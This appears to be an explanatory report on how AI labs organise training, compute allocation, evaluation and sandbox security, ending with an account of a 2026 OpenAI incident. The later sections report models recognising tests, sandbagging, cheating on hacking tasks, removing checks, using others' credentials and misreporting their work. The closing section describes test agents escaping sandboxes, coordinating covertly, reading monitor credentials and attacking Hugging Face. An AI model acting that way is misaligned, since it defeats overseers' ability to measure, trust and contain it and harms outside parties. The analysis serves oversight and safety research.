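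Someone must also decide which specialist teaches the final model to answer each question. According to *MOPD-Router* (2026), most developers label each question by subject. A request to write software for a statistical proof could reasonably go to either of two teams, so the label determines whose habits the final model learns.

*MOPD-Router* lists DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the other models that used this approach. Microsoft took a simpler route with MAI-Thinking-1. It combined three broader specialist models by training on their written answers, then ran one more round of reinforcement learning. Timbers approved of this caution because he had repeatedly seen recipes fail when teams changed too much at once. These examples come from developers that publish their recipes, so they reveal little about how OpenAI or Anthropic divides the work.

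### Reorganisations at Google and Meta

Google merged its Brain and DeepMind research groups into Google DeepMind in 2023 and moved the Gemini app team there the following year. Both research groups had built large language models, so the merger left fewer groups choosing a training recipe. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Google took the longest of the leading labs to organise its training well, and he mentioned its reorganisations and the confused launch of the chatbot Bard. But he counted Gemini among the successful groups. The timing is consistent with the merger having helped, but Google also had years to improve its data, chips and methods.

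Meta's reorganisation began with disappointment over Llama 4, which the company released in April 2025. Witman (2026) recounts in *A 44-minute call and a memo* that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg asked Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, for advice. Wang replied with a memo whose first two principles were that a lab needs a few very good people rather than many, and that it should be willing to start again. Meta then invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI and put Wang in charge of a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. That August, Meta divided the organisation into groups for frontier models, long-term research, products and infrastructure.

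After the division, Meta's executives still disagreed about what the models were for. NDTV's *New AI Venture Doesn't Scale Back Alexandr Wang's Role* summarised a New York Times account that Wang wanted to concentrate on catching up with Google and OpenAI, while two senior executives, Andrew Bosworth and Chris Cox, wanted to use Facebook and Instagram data to make products people would use. Wang also reportedly complained that Zuckerberg micromanaged the work. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and its best-known advocate of long-term research, left in November 2025. NDTV said he left to avoid reporting to Wang.

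In early 2026, Meta created another group, for applied AI engineering. According to an internal memo reported in The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division*, one of its two teams builds tools and the other handles tasks, data collection and evaluations. The group has up to 50 employees per manager, which fits Lambert's advice to expand data work outside the core team. But its head, Maher Saba, reports to Bosworth, the chief technology officer. Wang is therefore responsible for the models, while another executive controls the pay and priorities of people who produce some of the data and tests for them. NDTV reported that some of Wang's researchers had also moved to other managers, though its sources at Meta denied that the company was reducing his role.

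Wang was still running the superintelligence group in October 2026, about 16 months after he arrived, when it released Muse Wonder, its first model that Meta described as frontier-class. Meta planned to spend $130 billion to $145 billion on capital investment that year, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. New researchers, more chips and a fresh start could each have improved the model, and Meta introduced all three at roughly the same time as the new structure.

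## Who allocates compute

Everyone in the lab needs compute, including the training lead who is responsible for the recipe. Compute is the working capacity of the lab's chips, often counted in chip-hours. A head of safety may be authorized in writing to require a test, but the test can't run until someone schedules it on a cluster. Whoever allocates compute can therefore delay or shrink a project without formally rejecting it.

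A lab that runs short of compute can't quickly buy more. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said in a 2026 podcast interview that nobody can order a gigawatt of compute and receive it the following week. He spends 30% to 40% of his time on compute, according to Sozai's transcript of the interview, *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. If customer demand suddenly exceeds what the lab planned for, most of the extra chips have to come from another team.

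### What labs use the chips for

Exploratory experiments, the main training run and evaluation compete for a lab's chips, and evaluation often needs them shortly before a release. Safety researchers also need chips to study how models misbehave and how to control those models. Labs use more chips for internal deployment and for answering customers' requests with a trained model, which engineers call inference.

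Final training runs take a small share of compute spending. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. It estimated that only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (training data that models generate) and other research. The totals come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. They probably exclude the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

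Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for a planned sale of shares, reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates how much of that spending went to each use.

| Lab and period | Research, training and internal use | Serving customers |
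|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 74% | About 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | About 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | 27% for paying customers, up to 7% for free users |

The OpenAI figure for 2025 is from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The Anthropic percentages for 2025 follow from press reports that Epoch AI collected, including a company projection from late that year. The two companies may classify costs differently, so the change within each company is more informative than the comparison between them.

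OpenAI's serving share rose while Anthropic's fell, even though Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year before. Cheaper serving explains part of the fall. Anthropic also told investors that customers had consistently wanted more compute than the company had. The figures are consistent with Rao's statement that Anthropic will not let compute for model development drop below a certain level, even if serving customers becomes harder.

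Neither Epoch AI nor Tom's Hardware lists safety research separately in these breakdowns. It falls under research and training, which came to at least $5.9 billion for half a year at Anthropic.

### Shares, committees, queues and prices

Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and uses 40,000 to serve customers, 50,000 for training and general research, and 10,000 for safety research and evaluation. Then a popular new feature raises the number needed to serve customers to 60,000.

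If a lab has promised each group a fixed share of compute, safety teams with 10,000 chips keep them even when demand jumps and the lab has to turn customers away. Fixed shares help teams that would lose most arguments over compute, because they don't have to argue again every month. But chips sit idle when a team has nothing ready to run, and a team that fears a cut next year may fill its share with pointless jobs. Managers can also follow the rule in name only, by relabelling ordinary product tests as safety work or giving the safety team the oldest chips. When demand jumps, the lost sales are obvious to everyone, and the executive who set the share can usually suspend it.

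A central committee would compare the requests instead. Anthropic seems to allocate compute in roughly this way, beyond the minimum it reserves for model development. Rao described frank discussions in which each team explains what it would do with more compute and the group considers the return on investment. This method favors teams with measurable results and senior spokespeople. It also gives every team a reason to exaggerate. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, committee members who can't study each project have formal authority over the chips but little real authority.

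Safety research is at a disadvantage in such a discussion because its benefit may be a harm that never happens, while the return on serving customers is easy to calculate. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic earned about $1.10 for every dollar it spent on serving paying customers, and a year later it earned about $6.80. With customers waiting, a researcher who asked for $1 million worth of chips was in effect asking the company to give up as much as several million dollars in sales. The $6.80 is an average, so the next customer might have brought in less. Rao applied the same reasoning to his colleagues' use of Claude, saying the compute could bring in billions of dollars if employees stopped using the models.

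A priority queue leaves the hour-by-hour decisions to software, which runs the most important jobs first and pauses others when chips run short. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports an example from Project Rainier, a group of Amazon data centres, where Anthropic trained models on some chips in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when customers were busier. The lab gets more work out of the same chips, and people whose jobs can wait get capacity that would otherwise be idle.

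Staff can try to move their jobs up a queue by marking everything urgent, so someone has to check the labels. When demand jumps, the lowest-priority work loses compute first. If that is safety research, the lab in the example takes all 10,000 of the chips assigned to it before taking any from training. Some safety research can wait, but an evaluation that finishes after the release it was supposed to inform has lost most of its value.

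Under internal prices, teams pay for chip-hours out of their budgets, and the price rises with demand. Epoch AI gives $2 as the typical price of an hour on an Nvidia H100. At that price, a safety team with $10 million a month could buy 5 million chip-hours, enough to run about 6,800 chips all month. If a product launch pushes the price to $4, the same budget buys half as much, while the product team can pay the higher price out of its new revenue. Prices encourage teams to drop wasteful jobs, but also to book chips early, while they are cheap, and hold on to them. The lab could protect the safety team by granting it chip-hours instead of money, but that would be a return to fixed shares.

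Labs can combine these methods, as Anthropic apparently does with its minimum compute allocation for model development, its meetings and its evening training runs. The minimum protects safety research only if Anthropic counts that research as model development.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise of a fixed share of compute in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023). It said it was dedicating 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to working out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, led the new team.

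Further down the post, OpenAI added "over the next four years". It also called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute, including by scaling methods up to deployment. It was unclear how much of the 20% would go to the new team, how soon, and whether "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

Ten months later, about half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Fortune that it had never received anything close to 20%. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers request extra "flex" compute in between. The team's regular budget was far below the pledge, and leaders routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including Mira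 Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew was presumably also responsible for research that needed the same chips.

Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. He voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, and stopped working at OpenAI after Altman returned. Five of the sources said the shortage then got worse, while one said the team had been short of compute from the start. A committee can be expected to give less compute to a team that loses its senior spokesman, and the public promise evidently did not make up for the loss.

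The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn. But after resigning, Leike wrote under his own name that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people that same month.

Even a promise kept to the letter would have shrunk, because OpenAI based it on the compute it had in 2023. If a lab's compute grows 2.5 times a year, 20% of today's stock becomes 8% of the stock after one year and 3.2% after two:

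20% ÷ 2.5² = 3.2%

After four years it is about 0.5%.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute was equivalent to 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 stock is 20,600 chips, which would have been 5.3% of the total at the end of 2024 and 1.2% at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had promised 20% of its current compute instead, it would have owed about 349,000 chips by the end of 2025. A fixed number of chips remains useful for experiments on small models, but researchers who need to study the newest models will usually need more chips for each experiment.

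The timing was just as uncertain. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, and mentioned three possibilities. With the stock at the end of 2023 as the base, their consequences are very different.

| Meaning of the pledge | Chips in each of the first three years | Chips in the fourth year | Yearly allotment in the first three years as a share of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 |
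|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20,600 | 20,600 | 1.2% |
| 5% every year | 5,150 | 5,150 | 0.3% |
| 1% a year, then the remaining 17% | 1,030 | 17,510 | 0.06% |

The first version gives the team four times as much total compute as either of the others. Under the last one, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing until the summer of 2026 and still said it was on schedule. *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1% to 2% of compute. If that is right, the team received a small fraction of what most readers of the announcement would have expected, though possibly enough to satisfy the most generous reading of it.

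### Buying the compute that others will divide

The executives who sign contracts for chips determine how much compute a lab will have to allocate later. Anthropic told investors that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Its largest deals run for much longer.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion in rent on five-year leases | Only on default |
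| Google and other suppliers of its chips | $125–150 billion (estimated), for delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Not stated |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion, to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |

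Anthropic left the total blank in its prospectus. Tom's Hardware added these deals to smaller ones with Microsoft, Nscale, Lambda and AMD and got $782 billion to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cautions that a similar estimate by MarketWatch mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen. An earlier confidential draft gave a total of at least $518 billion over a decade. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, about 80% of that sum either could not be cancelled or would be owed even if Anthropic didn't use the capacity.

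These contracts affect how the company divides its chips. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five deals with the largest stated amounts will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion on hand, so the company is not about to run out of money. But when it must pay for chips whether or not it uses them, the person dividing them has a strong reason to give them to paying customers.

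Google makes a similar choice on a larger scale, dividing its chips among Google DeepMind, its other AI products and outside cloud customers, including Anthropic. Whoever decides this split influences how much compute two competing labs have for research. Outsiders know so little about the split that Epoch AI's estimate of DeepMind's share at the end of 2025 ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

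### Records that would make a safety share checkable

Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split, according to Tom's Hardware. Sharing makes good use of expensive chips. It also means that nobody can verify a safety allocation by pointing to a building full of machines, so a lab that promised one would need records. For each quarter, the owner of compute would have to write down:

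- the total against which the lab measures the share, its date, and whether it includes chips on order
- which kinds of work count as safety, and which teams may use the allocation
- the chip-hours granted, delivered and used, with the type of chip
- every request that someone refused or postponed, with that person's name and reason
- every change to the share, and who approved it

The chip-hours a team is granted, receives and uses for its intended work can differ widely. A lab with 100,000 chips has about 219 million chip-hours in a quarter, so a 10% share for safety is 21.9 million. If a priority queue pauses so many safety jobs that the teams receive only 17 million, and managers then use 5 million of those for ordinary product tests, 12 million are left for safety work. The lab could report a safety share of 10%, 7.8% or 5.5%, depending on whether it counted the hours granted, delivered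 or used for safety.

How a lab defines safety work matters even more. By Constantin's figures, OpenAI's new monitoring in August 2026 had a compute overhead of about 20%. A lab that counted such monitoring as safety work could announce a very large safety share without giving any compute to safety research, so someone who doesn't compete for the chips should decide what counts as safety work.

A pledge of money is easier to check than a pledge of compute. When OpenAI announced a grant for independent alignment research, it named the amount, $7.5 million, and the fund that would receive it. A log of flex requests would have made the Superalignment pledge easier to check, and it could have shown whether the refusals began before or after Sutskever's departure.

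## Evaluation and who measures the model

An evaluation team with plenty of computing power can still produce misleading results if the model's trainers control what the team measures. Trainers might choose an easy test, submit an unusual version of the model or publish only the best score. The amount of harm depends on what the evaluation is for.

### Four kinds of evaluation

| Evaluation | Decision it informs | Who should run it |
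|---|---|---|
| Training tests | Which change or saved version to keep | The training team |
| Public comparisons | Which lab's model to buy or use | An outside organisation, or a team the trainers don't manage |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Which safeguards a model needs, and whether to release it | A separate evaluation team |
| Product tests | Whether a version works in a particular product | The product team |

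Trainers need their own tests because they need answers quickly. Ai2's work on Tülu 3, for example, would have been much slower if another department had reviewed every saved version. A trainer who picks a flattering test at this stage mostly misleads her own team, which will probably discover the mistake in a later run.

The other evaluations inform people who usually can't check the work themselves, such as a customer comparing suppliers or a chief executive deciding on a release. Trainers whose managers reward them for shipping have a reason to make those results look good, and they can do so even on a well-known test. Reiter (2025) describes on his research blog how Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, and got much lower scores than OpenAI had published. Reiter thinks OpenAI's changes to the test were perhaps justifiable but made comparisons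 with other models meaningless.

Product tests belong with the product team because it knows what its customers are trying to do. But the team also wants to launch, so it should not be the only judge of whether the product could cause serious harm.

Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model can do, such as break into a computer network, while alignment tests measure whether it will misbehave when it has the chance. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers the second question much harder, and its *Investigating models for misalignment* describes alignment tests as "still nascent". Both kinds of test inform the same release decision, so one team can reasonably run both.

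### Llama 4 on a public leaderboard

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a website that shows users two anonymous answers to their question, asks which they prefer, and turns the votes into a score for each model. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick (quoted in Willison, 2025). That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, it was not the version people could download.

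LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the score. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version's answers in them were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena changed its policies and said, in a statement quoted by Willison, that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The downloadable version later ranked about 32nd, according to a social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

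Meta replied that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, points out that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But few readers of the announcement could have known how different the two versions were. Someone outside the training team with authority over published scores could have refused to advertise a result for a model that customers could not get.

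### The best of 27 scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. A lab could test many variants, release the one with the highest score and leave the other results unpublished.

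Even if all 27 variants were equally good, their scores would differ, because each score depends on a limited number of votes. Let σ be the standard deviation of this noise, a measure of its typical size. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a single score has only a 2.3% chance of being more than 2σ too high. The chance that at least one of 27 independent scores will be that far off is

1 − 0.9772²⁷ ≈ 46%

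On average, the best of the 27 scores is about 2σ above the true level. A lab that publishes only that score will therefore tend to overstate the model's quality, even if every vote was honest.

The size of σ in points is disputed. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with margins of error of about 21 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, σ was about 11 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates that choosing among 50 variants adds about 11 points when there are 3,000 votes, which would make σ about 5 points.

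| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best score | Points if σ is 11 | Points if σ is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 25 | 11 |

Both estimates are far below the boost of about 100 points that Singh and colleagues reported from a simulation of 10 variants. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the boost at about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. It also said that the margins of error around the scores of 1052 and 1069 overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but selecting the highest-scoring variant can turn such noise into a higher published score.

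LMArena's better argument is that variants differ in quality, so testing many helps a lab find its best one. If the real differences in quality are as large as the noise, with both standard deviations at 11 points, the highest of 27 scores will be about 31 points above the average variant, and roughly half of that lead will come from better quality.

LMArena also argued that the bias fades as new users vote. If LMArena counts old and new votes equally, an 11-point bias after 3,000 votes will shrink to 6.6 points after another 2,000 votes and to about 1 point after 27,000 more. But LMArena had been listing models once they had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing. The bias could therefore be largest on launch day, when journalists and customers were paying the most attention.

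Selection probably explains only a small part of the fall from second to about 32nd place. Four models scored between 1052 and 1069, which suggests that 22 points corresponds to about five places in that part of the table. Meta's customisation of the model probably mattered more. Outsiders don't know the scores of Meta's other variants, so they can't calculate how much the company gained by choosing among them.

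Both sides had interests in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a model developer that competed on the leaderboard and had complained that its model appeared there too rarely. LMArena was defending its own rules. It said they had been public since March 2024 and allowed any developer to test privately if there was capacity. It also said it ranked only models that their developers had released. Willison found this unconvincing, because a developer could still test dozens of models and release the one that happened to score highest.

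A lab can make the same mistake internally if a training lead picks the highest-scoring of 27 saved versions of a model and reports that score to the chief executive. The lab can avoid this by choosing the version with one test and reporting its score on another test that played no part in the choice.

A low score on a dangerous-capability test makes a model easier to launch. For example, a model might need stronger safeguards if it solves at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks. If its true rate is 52% and scores have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, a single test has about a 25% chance of producing a score below 50%. If the trainers can run the test five times and report only the lowest score, that chance rises to 77%. OpenAI's policy of treating each round of capability tests as a lower bound implies that the highest valid result should count.

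### What an evaluation team needs

A separate evaluation team needs its own compute and the final version of the model, with any safeguards it will have in use. If training continues after testing begins, the team can rerun a sample of its tests on the final version and repeat the full set if the results have changed by more than noise would explain.

The team should keep some tests secret from the trainers, because training on similar questions can raise a model's score. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The data helped little on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and is graded by an AI model, so the result is weak evidence about votes on the live site. But most labs' internal tests are more like ArenaHard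 than the live site, so the warning applies to them.

Evaluators also need the right to send their results to everyone involved in the release decision without asking the trainers first. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to cap private tests, for example at three variants at a time. Inside a lab, the evaluation team could record the test, the model version and the number of runs in advance, then circulate all the results. A lab may still be justified in withholding details that would help an attacker, but not in hiding that a bad result exists.

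Evaluators also need time before the launch date to design tests, read the logs and investigate surprises. If a failure happens once in 1,000 runs, they need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Software can do those runs quickly if there are enough chips, but someone still has to work out what went wrong.

### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI

OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4, but the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had only days to evaluate o3. Eight people familiar with the matter also told the newspaper that testing had fewer resources and was less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that one current tester called the approach "reckless".

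A longer testing period would not automatically have produced better tests, and the more specific complaints are about what OpenAI left out. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, a summary of the newspaper's report, includes the complaint that OpenAI had promised to test whether customised versions of its models could help someone make biological weapons. It had reportedly done so only with older, less capable models. These tests involve fine-tuning, which means training the model further on special data, as a determined attacker might. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for a newer model.

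A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints (versions saved before the end of training) instead of the models it released. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The evaluation team should be able to check whether that is true.

OpenAI also said automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said no standard required fine-tuning tests, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods. Automation is a reasonable answer to the complaint that testing time had shrunk from months to days, but a weaker one to the missing tests, which also required new data and outside experts.

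In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its existing deployment evaluations had missed unwanted behaviour that staff saw in a model designed to work alone for long periods. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on what staff had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring. Evaluators would have no time to do this if the first unexpected behaviour appeared a day before launch. By November 2026, OpenAI said that its new safety requirements were slowing releases, which suggests that it had accepted longer delays than in 2025.

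### When models recognise a test

Even a team with enough time and independence may get misleading results if the model realises it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two dangers. A model may do worse on purpose in a capability test, known as sandbagging, or it may appear safer and more cooperative than it is.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that the rate at which models recognize they are being tested ranges from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in an experimental model trained with reinforcement learning. Some models looked for files with names such as "grader.py" to find out how a test would score them. A model took more harmful covert actions when researchers suppressed its awareness of the test, and fewer when they increased it. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, an outside evaluator.

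Apparent progress is harder to interpret when models can recognize tests. After OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 to follow rules against scheming, its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warns that better recognition of tests may have distorted the results, so some of the improvement could have come from the model recognizing that it was being tested.

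Chinese labs have this problem too. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real use of Codex, the company's coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. These figures, OpenAI's newest, complicate the idea that models behave better when they notice a test.

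How the models interpreted the test's purpose may explain the gap. When a model correctly identified the test as one of respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it misidentified it as a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time. It may have treated the warning as one of those instructions and ignored it. Hsu and Arnesen caution that their test cases only approximately match real ones and that six models are a small sample.

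Awareness made models look safer in the experiments Hobbhahn described and less safe in OpenAI's study, so evaluators can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every safety score. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the test was still somewhat useful for comparing models, because models that did better on it also tended to do better in real use.

Capability scores can also be wrong. AISI gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking tasks with clear rules and found that each model tried to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% of 475 runs. Common methods included searching online for answers and attacking systems outside the task, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Successful cheating makes a model look more capable at the intended task than it is, although it may also reveal a dangerous skill.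 The models often did not admit to cheating, so evaluators have to examine the logs. AISI still treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

### Who should write the tests

A team that works entirely apart from the trainers will struggle to write tests that a new model can't distinguish from real use. OpenAI said in December 2026 that more capable models are better at detecting invented data, inconsistent replies from software tools and obstacles that seem designed to provoke them. A test may therefore stop working when a new generation of models arrives. Even a replay of a real conversation can be recognizable as a test if another model simulates the tools and makes a mistake.

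Evaluators therefore need material from people who see models at work, such as records of real tasks and copies of the software the models use. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reported that Anthropic has started building tests from real internal transcripts. Anthropic also warned that its models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect, and that realistic tests would not be enough on their own.

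Trainers and product staff can supply this material and help explain odd results without seeing the finished tests. If they train the model on those tests, it may learn what a test looks like as well as how to behave. A separate team should choose the final questions, keep some back and replace any that models start to recognise. It should also track how often model outputs mention being tested and what purpose they give for the test.

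OpenAI now combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and real use, and with auditor agents, which are AI systems that look for misbehaviour. It gives these agents considerable compute to vary the circumstances until something goes wrong. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. An evaluation team also needs access to monitoring data and the right to direct the auditor agents, because it would miss much of this evidence if it were responsible only for the fixed tests.

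These other sources also have weaknesses, since real use may not include rare failures and monitors can miss failures that do occur. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report on the same research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), said that models also sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

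## Platform, security and the models that run before release

Evaluators switch off a model's usual safeguards to test how well it could attack computer systems. Part of the platform job is to give them an environment where the model can do no harm. The breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic discovered in July 2026 began in such environments.

### What the platform owner decides

During a test, the model's commands run inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The platform owner has to decide what the sandbox can connect to, which credentials (passwords and digital keys) the model receives, what the lab records and how staff can stop a run.

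Strict isolation makes some tasks impossible. A model that writes software needs to install packages, which usually come from the internet. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the company's sandboxes got packages from a shared internal server instead. That server could fetch files from outside, so a single flaw in it could give a supposedly sealed sandbox access to the internet. Many runs also used the same login details for the server, which was convenient but made the runs harder to tell apart. Agents could also see traces of one another's activity.

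To stop a model, staff also need an accurate list of everywhere it is running. By 23 July, OpenAI's responders believed they had shut down every workload that used the model family involved. On 29 July they found another version and shut that down too.

### How four groups can leave nobody watching

Suppose a researcher asks for a sandbox where models can install packages. Infrastructure staff build it, security staff approve the network rules, and an evaluator starts 10,000 runs and waits for the scores. They have all done their jobs, but none of them has agreed to watch the models during the runs.

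More people do not necessarily make the lab safer, because each may rely on the others to notice a breakout. To use invented numbers, if each of the four had an independent 50% chance of noticing, at least one would notice about 94% of the time. If relying on the others made them so inattentive that each had only a 10% chance, the combined chance would fall to about 34%. One person with the explicit job of watching might have an 80% chance, which is better than four inattentive people combined.

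Infrastructure staff also have an incentive to keep rules loose, because a researcher who can't install a package complains the same morning, while an overly permissive network rule may cause no trouble for months. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that judging these staff only by how reliably the cluster runs would strengthen that incentive.

New kinds of behaviour may not clearly belong to any team. If one agent leaves a note for another on a package server, a security engineer may see harmless misuse of the server, while an alignment researcher might see agents cooperating in a way nobody intended. OpenAI concluded after the incident that such behaviour does not always fit the usual safety or security categories and can require several specialist teams to respond.

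### How OpenAI missed its own warnings

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Most of the attack was carried out by an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. OpenAI's published account mentions "on-call response staff" and "leaders" but does not name the person or team responsible for the evaluation.

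A cybersecurity tool monitored the research environment. OpenAI's best monitor was software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and the company used it on many large training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that this software did not run on these evaluations. The company had also switched off the model's safeguards for them.

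| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No recorded response from the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | The cybersecurity tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
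| 5 July | After the package server failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and removed the shared login details |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an attack on its systems | Asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | The cybersecurity tool raised another alert | Began to stop the runs about five and a half hours later |
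| 20 July | Hugging Face had already replaced some of the stolen credentials that OpenAI had found | Connected the two investigations and told Hugging Face |

The June alert had an owner, whether or not the May warning did. Responders correctly worked out that agents were using a message board to move around the network, but let the evaluation continue. OpenAI has not explained why. The responders may have thought this behavior was expected in a hacking test.

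The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. They repaired the server and blocked the route the agents had used to gain control, but did not address the agents' habit of working together. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July.

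The final delay, between the alert and the response, was shorter, but the agents gained further access during it. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to the tool that had raised the alert. By 15:59 they had full control of a machine underneath their sandbox. Responders began to stop the runs at 17:37, three minutes after an agent had solved the task it was working on.

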